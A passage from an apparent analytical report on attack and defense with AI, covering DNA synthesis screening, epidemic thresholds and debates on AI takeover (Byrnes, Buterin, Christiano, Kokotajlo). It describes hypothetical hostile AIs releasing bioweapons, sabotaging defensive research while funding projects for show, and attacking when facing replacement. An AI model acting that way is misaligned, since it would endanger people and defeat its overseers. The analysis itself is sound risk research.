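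Calif is more cautious, saying that no current model can find "all bugs" in response to simple prompts. The International AI Safety Report says the outcome depends partly on policy.

Murphy and Stone give the strongest reply to Anthropic's optimism. They accept that leading companies may soon find and repair flaws before releasing their software, and may even verify much of it. But they worry about the many companies that run old programs and install repairs late. Matching today's best defenders would not be enough for these companies, because attackers will be faster by then.

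The two views are compatible, since Anthropic's forecast is mainly about new code, while Murphy and Stone write about software that organizations already run. The length of the dangerous period in between is still in dispute. Anthropic's own figures suggest that it won't be short, because the queue of unrepaired flaws was still growing in November. For a hospital that takes more than a year to install a repair, the period would continue well after developers had cleared that queue.

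## Biology: defenses that take longer to deploy

Biological defenses take longer to deploy than software patches. A hospital may take more than a year to get around to installing a patch, but the installation takes minutes, and the developers can copy the patch for everyone at almost no cost. A new vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured, shipped in refrigerated trucks and given to people one at a time. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorize it until December.

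Contagion makes these delays more dangerous. If 100 people have a disease and the number of cases doubles every five days, there will be 6,400 cases after 30 days and, if nothing slows the spread, about 100 million after 100 days. A failure in one place can also affect others, because one infected traveler can start an outbreak in a city whose own defenses had not failed. Computer worms spread too, but a company can switch off its laptops for a weekend more easily than a city can keep everyone apart.

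### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories order custom DNA by sending a sequence to a company that builds it. Many of these companies *screen* orders by comparing the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key point for intercepting misuse, because that is when a digital design becomes physical material.

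Screening across DNA suppliers nearly follows the weakest-link rule, because a customer turned away by one supplier can try another. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. The share of orders screened is probably much higher, because Mehta and Hopkins find that major suppliers commonly screen and smaller ones are inconsistent. The rule also doesn't hold strictly, because a buyer who obtains dangerous DNA still needs the skill and equipment to do harm with it.

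Suppliers have a reason to free-ride. Zakaria and colleagues point out that suppliers that do little or no screening can offer lower prices and faster delivery, while careful suppliers bear the cost of protecting everyone.

Even suppliers that screen may do it badly. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped genetic material from the 1918 pandemic influenza virus that they should have withheld. The 36 included 12 of the 13 tested suppliers that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen. Such a promise is therefore weak evidence of protection unless somebody tests it. The result applies to practices in October 2023, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, so it can't show how well suppliers screen now.

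AI also makes screening harder, because it can design proteins that differ from the known ones in a supplier's database. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, 2025) tested four commercial screening systems on more than 75,000 AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins, as heise online reports, and the systems missed thousands of them. The researchers then worked with the screening companies on an update. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reports that the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences.

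The variants existed only as computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have worked as proteins. The 97% is also an average over a fixed set, and a strategic adversary would not choose from that set at random. Still, the response was encouraging. Screening is the one part of biological defense that is software, so suppliers could install the improvement without waiting for a factory. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre expected that recognizing dangerous proteins that resemble nothing known would be a harder problem.

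Google DeepMind has developed a watermark for AI-designed proteins that doesn't impair their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept that could give suppliers more confidence in what they ship. But a watermark can identify only designs from tools whose developers have adopted it.

### How much screening is enough?

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* proposes targets well short of perfection. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily, and a bad actor should not be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) restates these as goals for 2030.

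If exactly 80% of suppliers screen orders and 90% of those do it well, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier will meet an effective check 72% of the time. A buyer who knew which suppliers screen well could always avoid those checks. The protection these targets provide therefore depends heavily on keeping that knowledge from attackers.

A buyer's chance of getting an order filled also depends on what happens after a refusal. If a refused buyer can try another supplier, they have a 63% chance of getting the order filled within three random attempts. If every refusal instead leads to a report and the police stop the buyer, the chance stays at 28% however many suppliers there are, because the first refusal ends the attempt. Reporting lets careful suppliers make up for careless ones, which is normally impossible under the weakest-link rule.

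### The law in late 2026

Nucleic acid screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace it to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. Companies then developed screening software, and the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. A 2024 framework tied federal research funding to the use of suppliers that screen, but it relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves.

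On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced that framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. As CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) explains, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify the screening services that suppliers use. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders to the authorities, and keep records for at least eight years.

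The policy takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years. A single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so a university has good reason to watch its least careful laboratory.

The policy does not cover laboratories, companies or individuals without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States is not federally funded. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to. NIST's new duties also depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University, quoted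 by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money in time.

Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap, and NTI wants Congress to merge them into one law that covers every supplier. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in June, also calls for mandatory screening. Its supporters include the Nobel laureate David Baker and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Major American suppliers have also endorsed legislation, which would benefit suppliers that already pay for screening by making their competitors pay for it too.

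Elsewhere, binding rules are mostly still proposals. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would require screening throughout the EU market, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms, and Britain has detailed guidance but no mandate. Some large markets have no national policy.

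A country's law can affect foreign suppliers that want to sell there. American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins think rules for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That would help a great deal against a buyer who chooses suppliers without considering the rules, but less against one who looks for a supplier the rules don't cover.

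### Finding an outbreak early

Screening can't stop a natural outbreak or an attacker who gets a pathogen some other way, so the next defense is to notice an outbreak while it is small. Early detection partly follows the summation rule, because each clinic that tests for unusual infections adds to the chance of detecting an outbreak.

Suppose each case has a 5% chance of turning up at a clinic that would recognize it. Health officials can then expect to learn of the outbreak at about the twentieth case. With twice as many such clinics, they would learn of it at about the tenth case, which is one doubling time sooner, or five days in the earlier example. Doubling the number of clinics again would gain another five days but cost twice as much as the first doubling. Monitoring therefore has diminishing returns, although a few days can matter a lot when cases are multiplying.

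But the sum hides gaps, because an outbreak that begins where nobody is looking is closer to a weakest-link problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat.

### Designing, making and delivering countermeasures

Vaccine and drug design is close to a best-shot problem, and AI should speed up the search for candidates, but that shortens only the first stage. If design takes ten days, trials take 150 and production takes another 100, cutting design to one day shortens the total by about 3%. Trials are hard to rush because researchers have to wait to see who gets sick and whether side effects appear.

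Vaccine doses from separate factories add up, but each factory's output is limited by its scarcest input. A factory with material for ten million doses and vials for only four million can ship four million. A country that pays for more vaccine without checking the supply of vials may get no extra protection.

Vaccine delivery depends mostly on the sum of defenders' efforts, but some defenders still lag behind. A region with few nurses or refrigerators receives its doses late, and people who distrust the vaccine may never take it. Unvaccinated people can't simply be cut off from others the way an unrepaired server can be disconnected from a network.

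### Protection that doesn't depend on the pathogen

Some defenses work before anyone knows what the pathogen is. Ventilation, air filters and suitable ultraviolet lamps remove or disable airborne particles whatever disease they carry, even if a virus has mutated so that a vaccine no longer works against it.

In a simple model of a well-mixed room, the dose people inhale is inversely proportional to the supply of clean air. If a person in a meeting has a 20% chance of infection, tripling the clean air cuts that chance to about 7%. Increasing the clean air helps much less when two people talk face to face, and it does nothing about diseases that spread through food, water or insects.

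Respirators, close-fitting masks that filter the air, can cover some of the gaps. They matter most for workers who keep power, water, food and hospitals running. These services nearly follow the weakest-link rule, since a hospital with plenty of doctors still can't operate without electricity. A government can stockpile respirators years in advance, but it also has to make sure they fit and people know how to wear them.

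Clean air has a free-rider problem because an office owner who installs filters pays the whole bill, while some of the benefit goes to the families and neighbors of the people who work there. Owners will therefore tend to install too little filtration unless building codes require it or subsidies help pay for it. Cleaner air also reduces ordinary colds and influenza, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes.

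### Why incomplete protection can stop an epidemic

These measures don't have to protect everybody. Like an attack on a divided computer network, an epidemic dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average. Epidemiologists call this average the *reproduction number*.

Suppose a disease has a reproduction number of 3 in a city of ten million people who have no protection. A vaccine fully protects 80% of those who receive it and does nothing for the rest. Cleaner air in the city's buildings cuts transmission by 40%. If people mix evenly and a release first infects ten of them, the results are:

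| Share vaccinated | Reproduction number, ordinary air | Expected cases | Reproduction number, cleaner air | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.80 | large epidemic | 1.08 | large epidemic |
| 60% | 1.56 | large epidemic | 0.94 | 156 |
| 70% | 1.32 | large epidemic | 0.79 | 48 |
| 80% | 1.08 | large epidemic | 0.65 | 28 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 63 | 0.50 | 20 |

If 70% of the city takes the vaccine, neither vaccination nor cleaner air is enough alone. With ordinary air, the epidemic would infect about 1.9 million people if nobody changed their behavior. With cleaner air, it would end after about 48 cases, even though 4.4 million residents would still have no immunity. Those residents would be mostly safe because an infected person would be unlikely to pass the disease to enough of them to keep it going, whereas under the strict weakest-link rule, any one of them would be enough for the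 attacker to win.

Because of the threshold, extra protection can be worth more when other measures are already in place. Without cleaner air, raising vaccination from 50% to 70% makes the epidemic smaller but doesn't prevent it. With cleaner air, the same increase reduces an epidemic to a small outbreak. A government that judges each measure separately could reject both as inadequate.

Defenders therefore don't need saturation, in the earlier sense of covering practically every route, to stop a contagious disease. They need enough coverage to bring the reproduction number below one, plus a margin for error. The margin matters because, with 60% of people vaccinated and cleaner air, a slightly more contagious disease would push the number back above one.

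### When the threshold doesn't help

The threshold limits how far each release spreads, but not the number of releases. In the city with 70% vaccinated and cleaner air, a thousand separate releases that each infected ten people would lead to about 48,000 cases. If the releases involved different diseases, the vaccine might work against only one of them. The others, if equally contagious, would have a reproduction number of 1.8 with cleaner air alone, so they would spread.

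Simultaneous outbreaks can also overwhelm defenses that have a fixed capacity. Suppose a city keeps the reproduction number at 0.8 only because health workers prevent 30% of transmission by tracing the contacts of each case. If there are too many outbreaks for them to trace, the number rises to 1.14, and outbreaks that would have died out begin to grow.

The herd immunity threshold is irrelevant to agents that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax sent by mail. The harm depends on how many people the attack reaches directly. If it would make 100,000 unprotected people ill, and 70% of them have had a vaccine that works 80% of the time, 44,000 still become ill. Each additional vaccination helps, but no level of coverage protects the people who remain unvaccinated. Preventing the attack, filtering the air and treating people quickly therefore matter more for such agents.

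The disease can also spread through one district while the city as a whole appears safely below the threshold. If the district's residents mostly meet one another and only 20% of them are vaccinated, the reproduction number there is about 1.5 even with cleaner air. All of these figures assume that protection is already in place. A vaccine that arrives after the epidemic has peaked protects few people, however many doses factories eventually make.

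### Does biology favor attackers?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity. One study can't settle this, particularly since the balance differs between a contagious disease and a toxin, and between a country with stockpiles and one without. The report also states that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't demonstrate that the models would provide such help.

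An attacker can prepare in secret and choose when to begin, while a defender who relies on vaccines may be able to start only after the first cases appear. AI can speed up design for both, but the defender then has to run trials and vaccinate millions of people. Equal progress in design could therefore help the attacker more, at least for a while.

Attackers also face physical bottlenecks. They need materials, equipment and practical skill, and mistakes can expose or infect them. Screening exploits one of these bottlenecks. The argument that attackers have the advantage is also weakest against defenses already in place before an attack. Cleaner air and stockpiled respirators don't depend on identifying the pathogen quickly, and they also help against accidents and natural outbreaks.

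Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, considers DNA screening necessary but only one of many tools. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026) likewise treats prevention as one part of defense, alongside detection, attribution, response and resilience. Resilience can deter an attacker as protecting the port did, by making an attack less rewarding. It will deter a government with something to lose more reliably than it will deter a person who would be satisfied with a small outbreak.

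General-purpose defenses are slow to deploy. Fitting air filters in a city's schools, offices and hospitals could take years, and a half-finished program may leave the reproduction number above one. Until the work is finished, safety depends more on making attacks harder to prepare, through DNA screening and limits on access to the most capable AI models.

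## Whether society could hold out against hostile advanced AI

Most of the attackers described so far are people with AI tools, and someone who breaks into a hospital usually wants money or records. But an AI system that set out to take control of the world might combine hacking, disease and persuasion, and if it won, there might be nobody left who could fight back. No such attack has happened, so both sides of the debate rely on arguments, models and invented scenarios.

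Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, takes a pessimistic view. The essay concerns *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Byrnes argues that in many scenarios, powerful and well-behaved AGIs would fail to protect the world from out-of-control ones, and that better cybersecurity, global coordination and more resilient societies probably wouldn't change this. Combined with points that other writers have added, the argument runs roughly like this:

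1. Destroying something can cost far less than protecting it.
2. Law, distrust and caution hold back friendly AI systems but not hostile ones.
3. Defenders don't have the resources to protect everything.
4. A hostile AI that wins in one domain sufficient for takeover has beaten all the other defenses too.
5. The first failure may be final.
6. So once capable hostile AI exists, society will sooner or later lose to it.

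Byrnes sees only extreme solutions. People could forcefully prevent anyone from building AGI, rely on friendly AGIs that would not let people correct them or shut them down, or build a massive defense system against all AGIs after one had caused a catastrophe. Byrnes thinks people are unlikely to do any of these.

### Destruction can cost less than protection

One person with a match can destroy in an hour a house that took a year to build. But a town can make its houses much harder to burn by building them with brick and installing sprinklers.

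Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has made a program out of this idea. He argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that some technologies can offset the dangers of others, but that people have to choose them deliberately because the pursuit of profit won't reliably produce them. He calls the program d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (*d/acc*, 2025). It holds that people should speed up defensive technologies more than offensive ones, without putting one authority in charge of everyone's defense.

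In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) tests the idea on a well-known scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's worst ending, a *superintelligence*, an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030. It waits until almost everyone is infected, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

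Buterin thinks defenders could make this much harder. He suggests that cleaner air might cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Epidemiologists usually put the reproduction number of measles between 12 and 18 among people with no immunity, so these measures would be just about enough to stop it.

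The margin is thin, though. If cleaner air reached only the places where two-thirds of transmission happens, it would cut transmission by a factor of 2 instead of 4. A disease with a reproduction number of 15 would then still spread, with each case causing about 1.7 more. Buterin also wants sensors to detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment, so that an infection couldn't spread worldwide unnoticed.

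Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that protecting potential victims is better than hunting attackers when both are possible, but doubts that protection is always feasible. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everybody body armor isn't feasible. That seems right, so feasibility has to be judged one threat at a time. But police can catch murderers only if they are stronger than the murderers, so Kokotajlo thinks the most powerful AI systems at any given time have to be trustworthy, while weaker ones might be allowed to misbehave.

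It is also unclear whether anyone will build the defenses. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots can encourage. That would have been far easier than refitting the world's buildings. Buterin concedes that many of his measures look unrealistic on a short timeline, but replies that the scenario itself assumes astonishing progress. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to install lamps and filters.

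### Friendly AI systems face limits that hostile ones ignore

A hostile AI can copy itself onto hacked servers, spend stolen money and trick people into helping it. A defensive AI that obeys the law may need the owner's permission before it accesses one of those servers. If the hostile AI doubles its number of copies every 12 hours, one copy becomes 64 during a three-day wait for permission.

Obeying the law also has advantages. Lawful defenders can openly buy computers, hire staff, call the police and ask the public for help, while a hostile AI has to hide, at least at first. Governments can also grant some permissions in advance, such as letting defenders isolate an infected server immediately and hear the owner's objections later.

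Limits on defensive AIs slow them down, but also protect people from them. Loosening those limits much further is risky, because a defensive AI with sweeping powers would be very dangerous if it turned out to be hostile. Relying on friendly AGIs that people can't correct has the same problem.

A harder problem is that the defenses might come from AI systems that can't be trusted. Abram Demski, another AI researcher, objects in the same discussion that in the AI 2027 scenario, all the best AI systems belong to one hostile coalition. They could avoid inventing any defensive technology that threatened their plans, or supply a poor version of it.

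Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeover, suggests that a developer could check its AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asking human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be evidence against the AI, and the developer could retrain it. Kokotajlo expects the warning signs to be more ambiguous. An AI could fund impressive projects for show while neglecting the few that would stop it, and its overseers would probably never agree that this proved anything. But he accepts that things would be different at a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI.

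Davidson's check should work reasonably well while experts can still recognize a good defensive idea, but it becomes weaker as the AI's work gets harder for them to follow.

### Defenders can't afford to protect everything

In 2019 Paul Christiano described a reason for optimism. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and a hostile AI controls 1%. If people divide into 99 groups that each hold 1%, each group can copy whatever the AI does to gain influence. With the same resources and methods, each group should do about as well as the AI, so people should end up with about 99% of the influence. The argument assumes that people can copy the AI's methods, which Christiano calls the *strategy-stealing assumption*.

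He also lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to make an AI do what they want (the problem of *alignment*). In that case, only the hostile side can use the strategy of building a very capable AI.

Several other exceptions arise because people are fragile. An AI that doesn't care about human survival can threaten to release a plague, and people have no equivalent threat in return. It can also manipulate the people whose wishes a friendly AI follows, and some goals may be easier to talk people into than others. A small faction can demand half of everything by threatening to destroy all of it, and a reckless faction can take risks that others won't.

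AI systems with simple goals might also cooperate better than 99 groups of people. People spend much of their resources on the present. If they put only a tenth of their 99% toward long-term influence and the AI puts in all of its 1%, the AI's share of the resources spent on long-term influence rises to about 9%. The remaining exceptions, which matter less for defense, are changes in values between generations, institutions with their own agendas, and speculation about simulated civilizations.

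Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. He added that a majority can often stop a minority instead of copying it.

His argument is about shares of influence, so it resembles the version of the Lotto game in which each side counts the targets it wins. The picture changes if there are *fatal targets*, any one of which would give the attacker lasting control. The one-breach formula then gives the defender these chances of holding them all:

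| Defender's resources relative to the attacker's | 1 fatal target | 10 fatal targets | 100 fatal targets | 1,000 fatal targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10 times | 95% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 times | 99.5% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 1,000 times | 99.95% | 99.5% | 95% | 50% |

Society has even odds when the ratio of its resources to the attacker's equals the number of fatal targets. Someone who gives society a 95% chance is in effect assuming that the ratio is ten times the number of targets, and a 99% chance requires fifty times. With Christiano's split of 99 to 1, society is fairly safe if there are ten fatal targets and has roughly even odds if there are a hundred. Two people who agree on how computing power is divided can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they assume different numbers of targets.

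Most successful attacks wouldn't let an attacker take over the world. Shutting down every hospital in a city would be terrible, for example, but it wouldn't give the attacker that much power. This favors the defenders, who can concentrate on the shorter list of targets that would. But that list can grow quickly depending on how one counts. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. If seizing any one arsenal were enough to take over the world, a defender with ten times the attacker's resources would have a 55% chance of holding all nine, compared with 95% if there were only one.

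Defenders can also start before the attacker exists. Air filters, verified software and secure data centers count toward the defender's budget on the first day of an attack if they still work by then. But in the formula, the attacker can also save up for one large strike, which seems a fair assumption for an AI that can wait until it is ready.

### One domain may be enough

Some writers on AI takeover extend the weakest-link rule to whole domains, such as hacking or biology, in a "single domain theorem". The theorem is that if an attacker can win in one domain that is sufficient for takeover, it defeats the whole defense, however strong the other parts are.

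The weakest-link argument is hard to dispute as logic, because if success in one domain is sufficient for an attacker to win, defenders have to protect every such domain. Whether any domain is sufficient is still an open question. The biological attack in AI 2027 works only if at least four things go right. The infection has to spread unnoticed, reach nearly everyone and respond to the trigger, and the drones have to find the survivors. If each step independently had an 80% chance of working, the whole plan would succeed only 41% of the time.

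Requiring an attacker to succeed at several steps is less reassuring if one success makes the next easier. Buterin says his own defenses would work only if the hostile AI does not control the local authorities that run physical security, cannot hack every region's defenses at once, and does not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. An AI good enough at hacking or persuasion could therefore remove the biological defenses without special skill in biology.

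Buterin thinks defenders can meet all three conditions. They would need locally run security that doesn't depend on one supplier, much more secure software and hardware, and personal AI assistants that warn people about manipulation. Not everyone would need an assistant at first, because politicians, officials and key programmers make many of the important decisions. He finds that many of them already consult several AI systems.

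Local control works like keeping backups. Suppose a hostile AI has ten times the defenders' resources. If it has to defeat only one central authority, the defenders hold out 5% of the time. If it has to defeat 20 independent authorities, the formula for backups raises that to 75%. The 75% figure assumes that the defenders secretly concentrate their strength in one of the 20 places, so it fits hidden refuges better than 20 cities that each guard themselves. It also assumes that the places share no weakness, such as a flaw in security software that all 20 use.

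### The first failure may be final

Many attacks cause limited damage, and a society that survives them can learn from them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) build on this idea in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, where they define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. They think society will need to adapt because limits on AI development get harder to enforce as costs fall. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

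Their framework has three parts. *Avoidance* makes a harmful use of AI harder or less worthwhile, *defense* makes it less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the damage if it does. Against attacks on a power grid, avoidance might mean agreements to prosecute attackers across borders. Defense could include AI that finds and fixes flaws, and remedy backup generators for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

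The effects of avoidance, defense and remedy multiply. Suppose a country faces 100 attacks a year, 20% succeed, and each success costs $10 million, for an expected annual loss of $200 million. If avoidance halves the number of attacks, defense halves their success rate, and remedy halves the cost of each success, the loss falls to $25 million. If the damage is irreversible, so that remedy does nothing, the loss falls only to $50 million.

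Bernardi and colleagues also apply the framework to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems to make them better, until nobody can oversee the results. Avoidance means restricting automation in high-stakes roles, and defense means human approval, audits and protection for whistleblowers. As a remedy, they suggest that a government agency could remove harmful AI decision-makers from power, much as antitrust agencies act against companies.

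That remedy requires a government that still has power over the AI, and a successful takeover would end that power. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some risks may cause permanent damage if they go unchecked even for a while, and that AI may create problems faster than society can solve them. Society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after people widely understood them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes present efforts to build resilience against AI as "uneven and largely untested".

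If society can't recover from some failures, defenders also have to prevent those failures every time. A society with a 95% chance of surviving each serious attempt has about a 60% chance of surviving ten independent ones.

A hostile AI may not get many attempts, because a failed attack can be final for the attacker as well as the defender. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position. Suppose such an AI values full control at 100, its present position at 70, and the result of a failed attack at zero. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 70%. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it next month might value its position at only 5, and would attack at any chance above 5%. The threat of retaliation is therefore a better defense against established AI systems than against ones that expect to lose their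 position anyway.

### How far ahead the attacker is

An AI of roughly human ability could be dangerous, since it could run many copies of itself and work without rest. But defenders can run copies too, so the side with more computing power has an advantage, and the resource table is a reasonable guide to which side that is. A superintelligence could do much more with each computer, which might offset an opponent's much larger number of computers.

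Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how long a lead must be to be decisive. Kokotajlo fears that friendly AI systems six months behind a hostile one would lose, and would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, at least one of those companies would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

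How much such a lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose defenders have 100 times the attacker's computing power and there are ten fatal targets, but the attacker's AI is ahead. If "improvement" means how much an AI can accomplish with a given amount of computing power, the defenders' chances are:

| AI improvement | Attacker three months ahead | Attacker six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
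| Doubles every year | 94% | 93% |
| Doubles every three months | 90% | 80% |
| Doubles every month | 60% | 8% |

Whether the attacker's lead is three months or six hardly matters if the effectiveness of each computer doubles every year. But if it doubles every month, a six-month lead makes each of the attacker's computers worth 64 of the defenders', which eliminates most of the defenders' advantage.

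Davidson replies that both a takeover and the rollout of physical defenses would take years, so a delay of six months seems tolerable. That's plausible if the attacker needs factories and robots, but much less so if it can win through software alone or by persuading people to build the factories for it.

Defenses that don't depend on outthinking the attacker hold up best against a superintelligence. A filter removes airborne particles however clever their designer was, and a computer with no network connection is hard to hack from a distance. A superior attacker would look for a way around such defenses. Buterin admits that his biological measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, though he doubts that either could bring a sudden and complete victory. Demski replies that a superintelligence would probably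 find a better method than any that people can list. In the model, that method would be a fatal target on which the defenders had spent nothing.

Other replies become much weaker. People can't copy a strategy that they don't understand. A long chain of steps is little obstacle if each step is nearly certain to work. Raising the chance of success per step from 80% to 99% raises the success rate of the four-step biological plan from 41% to 96%. Retaliation deters only an attacker who can't disable it first. An attacker that wanted control and could choose freely would pick attacks whose damage wasn't bounded, so it helps little that most attacks do bounded damage.

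Playing hostile AI systems against one another might help a little. Lukas Finnveden expects several hostile superintelligences to join forces against humanity and divide what they gain. Another participant in the discussion suggests that one of three such AIs might prefer to side with people if they offered it, say, 80% of future resources, since it would get only a third by sharing with the other two. Thane Ruthenis objects that people couldn't enforce the deal, and that any tools the AI gave them to verify the deal would have hidden flaws. Bargaining seems more promising with an AI of roughly human ability, which would find it harder to plant flaws that nobody noticed.

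### What the main participants think now

Buterin agreed in 2025 that defense is unrealistic if one party gets far ahead of everyone else. He concluded that the world should avoid this by spreading AI capabilities widely enough for others to keep up. Kokotajlo shares some of this worry and doesn't think a single dominant AI is the only way forward, but he would rather countries coordinate on AI development.

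But spreading capabilities also creates more possible attackers. A defender with a 95% chance of surviving one attacker has a 77% chance of surviving five who strike independently. Whether that is better than facing a single attacker with a lead depends on the size of the lead. In the example above, facing the five is much better than facing one who is six months ahead if AI capabilities double every month, but worse if they improve at either of the slower rates.

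Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026) argues against a plan that Scott Alexander wants to keep as an option. Under it, the AI companies most concerned with safety would get as far ahead as they could, pause to make their AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. If that one AI turned out to be hostile, nobody else would be close enough to resist it. Buterin claims only "medium confidence" in his views.

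Buterin's program has grown since 2023. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he still wants many organizations to have defensive AI tools. He now suggests physically splitting a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, among several jurisdictions so that no single organization could easily control the whole model.

Christiano has become more worried, or at least more urgent. In 2019 he wrote that he thought people could solve alignment. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that he now thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. If AI development doesn't slow down, he sees a one-in-three chance that within a year there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, and he expects people would have very little chance of competing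 with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes his view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

These are one person's forecasts, and they don't contradict the strategy-stealing argument, which depends on people having AI they can trust. But they suggest that the exception Christiano ranked first may determine the outcome. He wants the leading companies to pause progress in AI algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Buterin is hopeful about defense, but he also wants superintelligence to arrive later, so that society has ten years to prepare rather than three.

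## Stopping attacks at the source

Buterin and Christiano both want more time before superintelligence arrives, and prevention can provide some. It can also mean keeping strong AI away from attackers, or convincing them that using it isn't worth the risk. Whether any of these measures is a better use of resources than more defense depends largely on how much it requires.

### The price of prevention

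In the one-breach Lotto game, a well-funded defender suffers a breach with probability nY/(2X), where n is the number of targets, Y the attacker's budget and X the defender's. If m such attackers each try once against the same standing defense, the expected number of breaches is

m × nY/(2X)

In a hypothetical example, a country has 100 targets and a defense budget of 5,000 units, and it faces 20 attackers with 1 unit each. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure these quantities precisely. Each attacker has a 1% chance of success, so the country can expect 0.2 breaches. Doubling the defense budget would halve that, but so would halving the number of attackers, their budgets, or the number of exposed targets. If the 5,000 units cost $5 billion, doubling them costs another $5 billion, while a measure that stopped half the attackers for $1 billion would achieve the same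 reduction for $4 billion less.

The gains from defense and prevention also multiply. Cutting expected breaches to a quarter through defense alone would take an extra $15 billion, because the second doubling costs twice as much as the first. Combining one doubling with the $1 billion measure would achieve the same cut for $6 billion. Prevention also gets more expensive as it expands, because the attackers who are easiest to stop are usually stopped first, so a sensible country will normally spend on both.

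The formula fails if the defender has few resources. With only 50 units, the country would lose to each attacker 75% of the time. Doubling its budget would only reduce that to 50%, while stopping half the attackers would still halve the number of breaches.

It can also mislead when there are many attackers and a single breach is fatal. With 500 independent attackers who each have a 1% chance of succeeding, at least one succeeds 99.3% of the time. Stopping half of them only lowers that to 92%. Attackers also differ in strength. If one of the original 20 had 10 units, stopping that one would do as much good as stopping ten of the others. Attackers who learn from one another's failures will do better than the formula predicts.

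### What each measure lowers

| Measure | What it mainly lowers | How it can fail |
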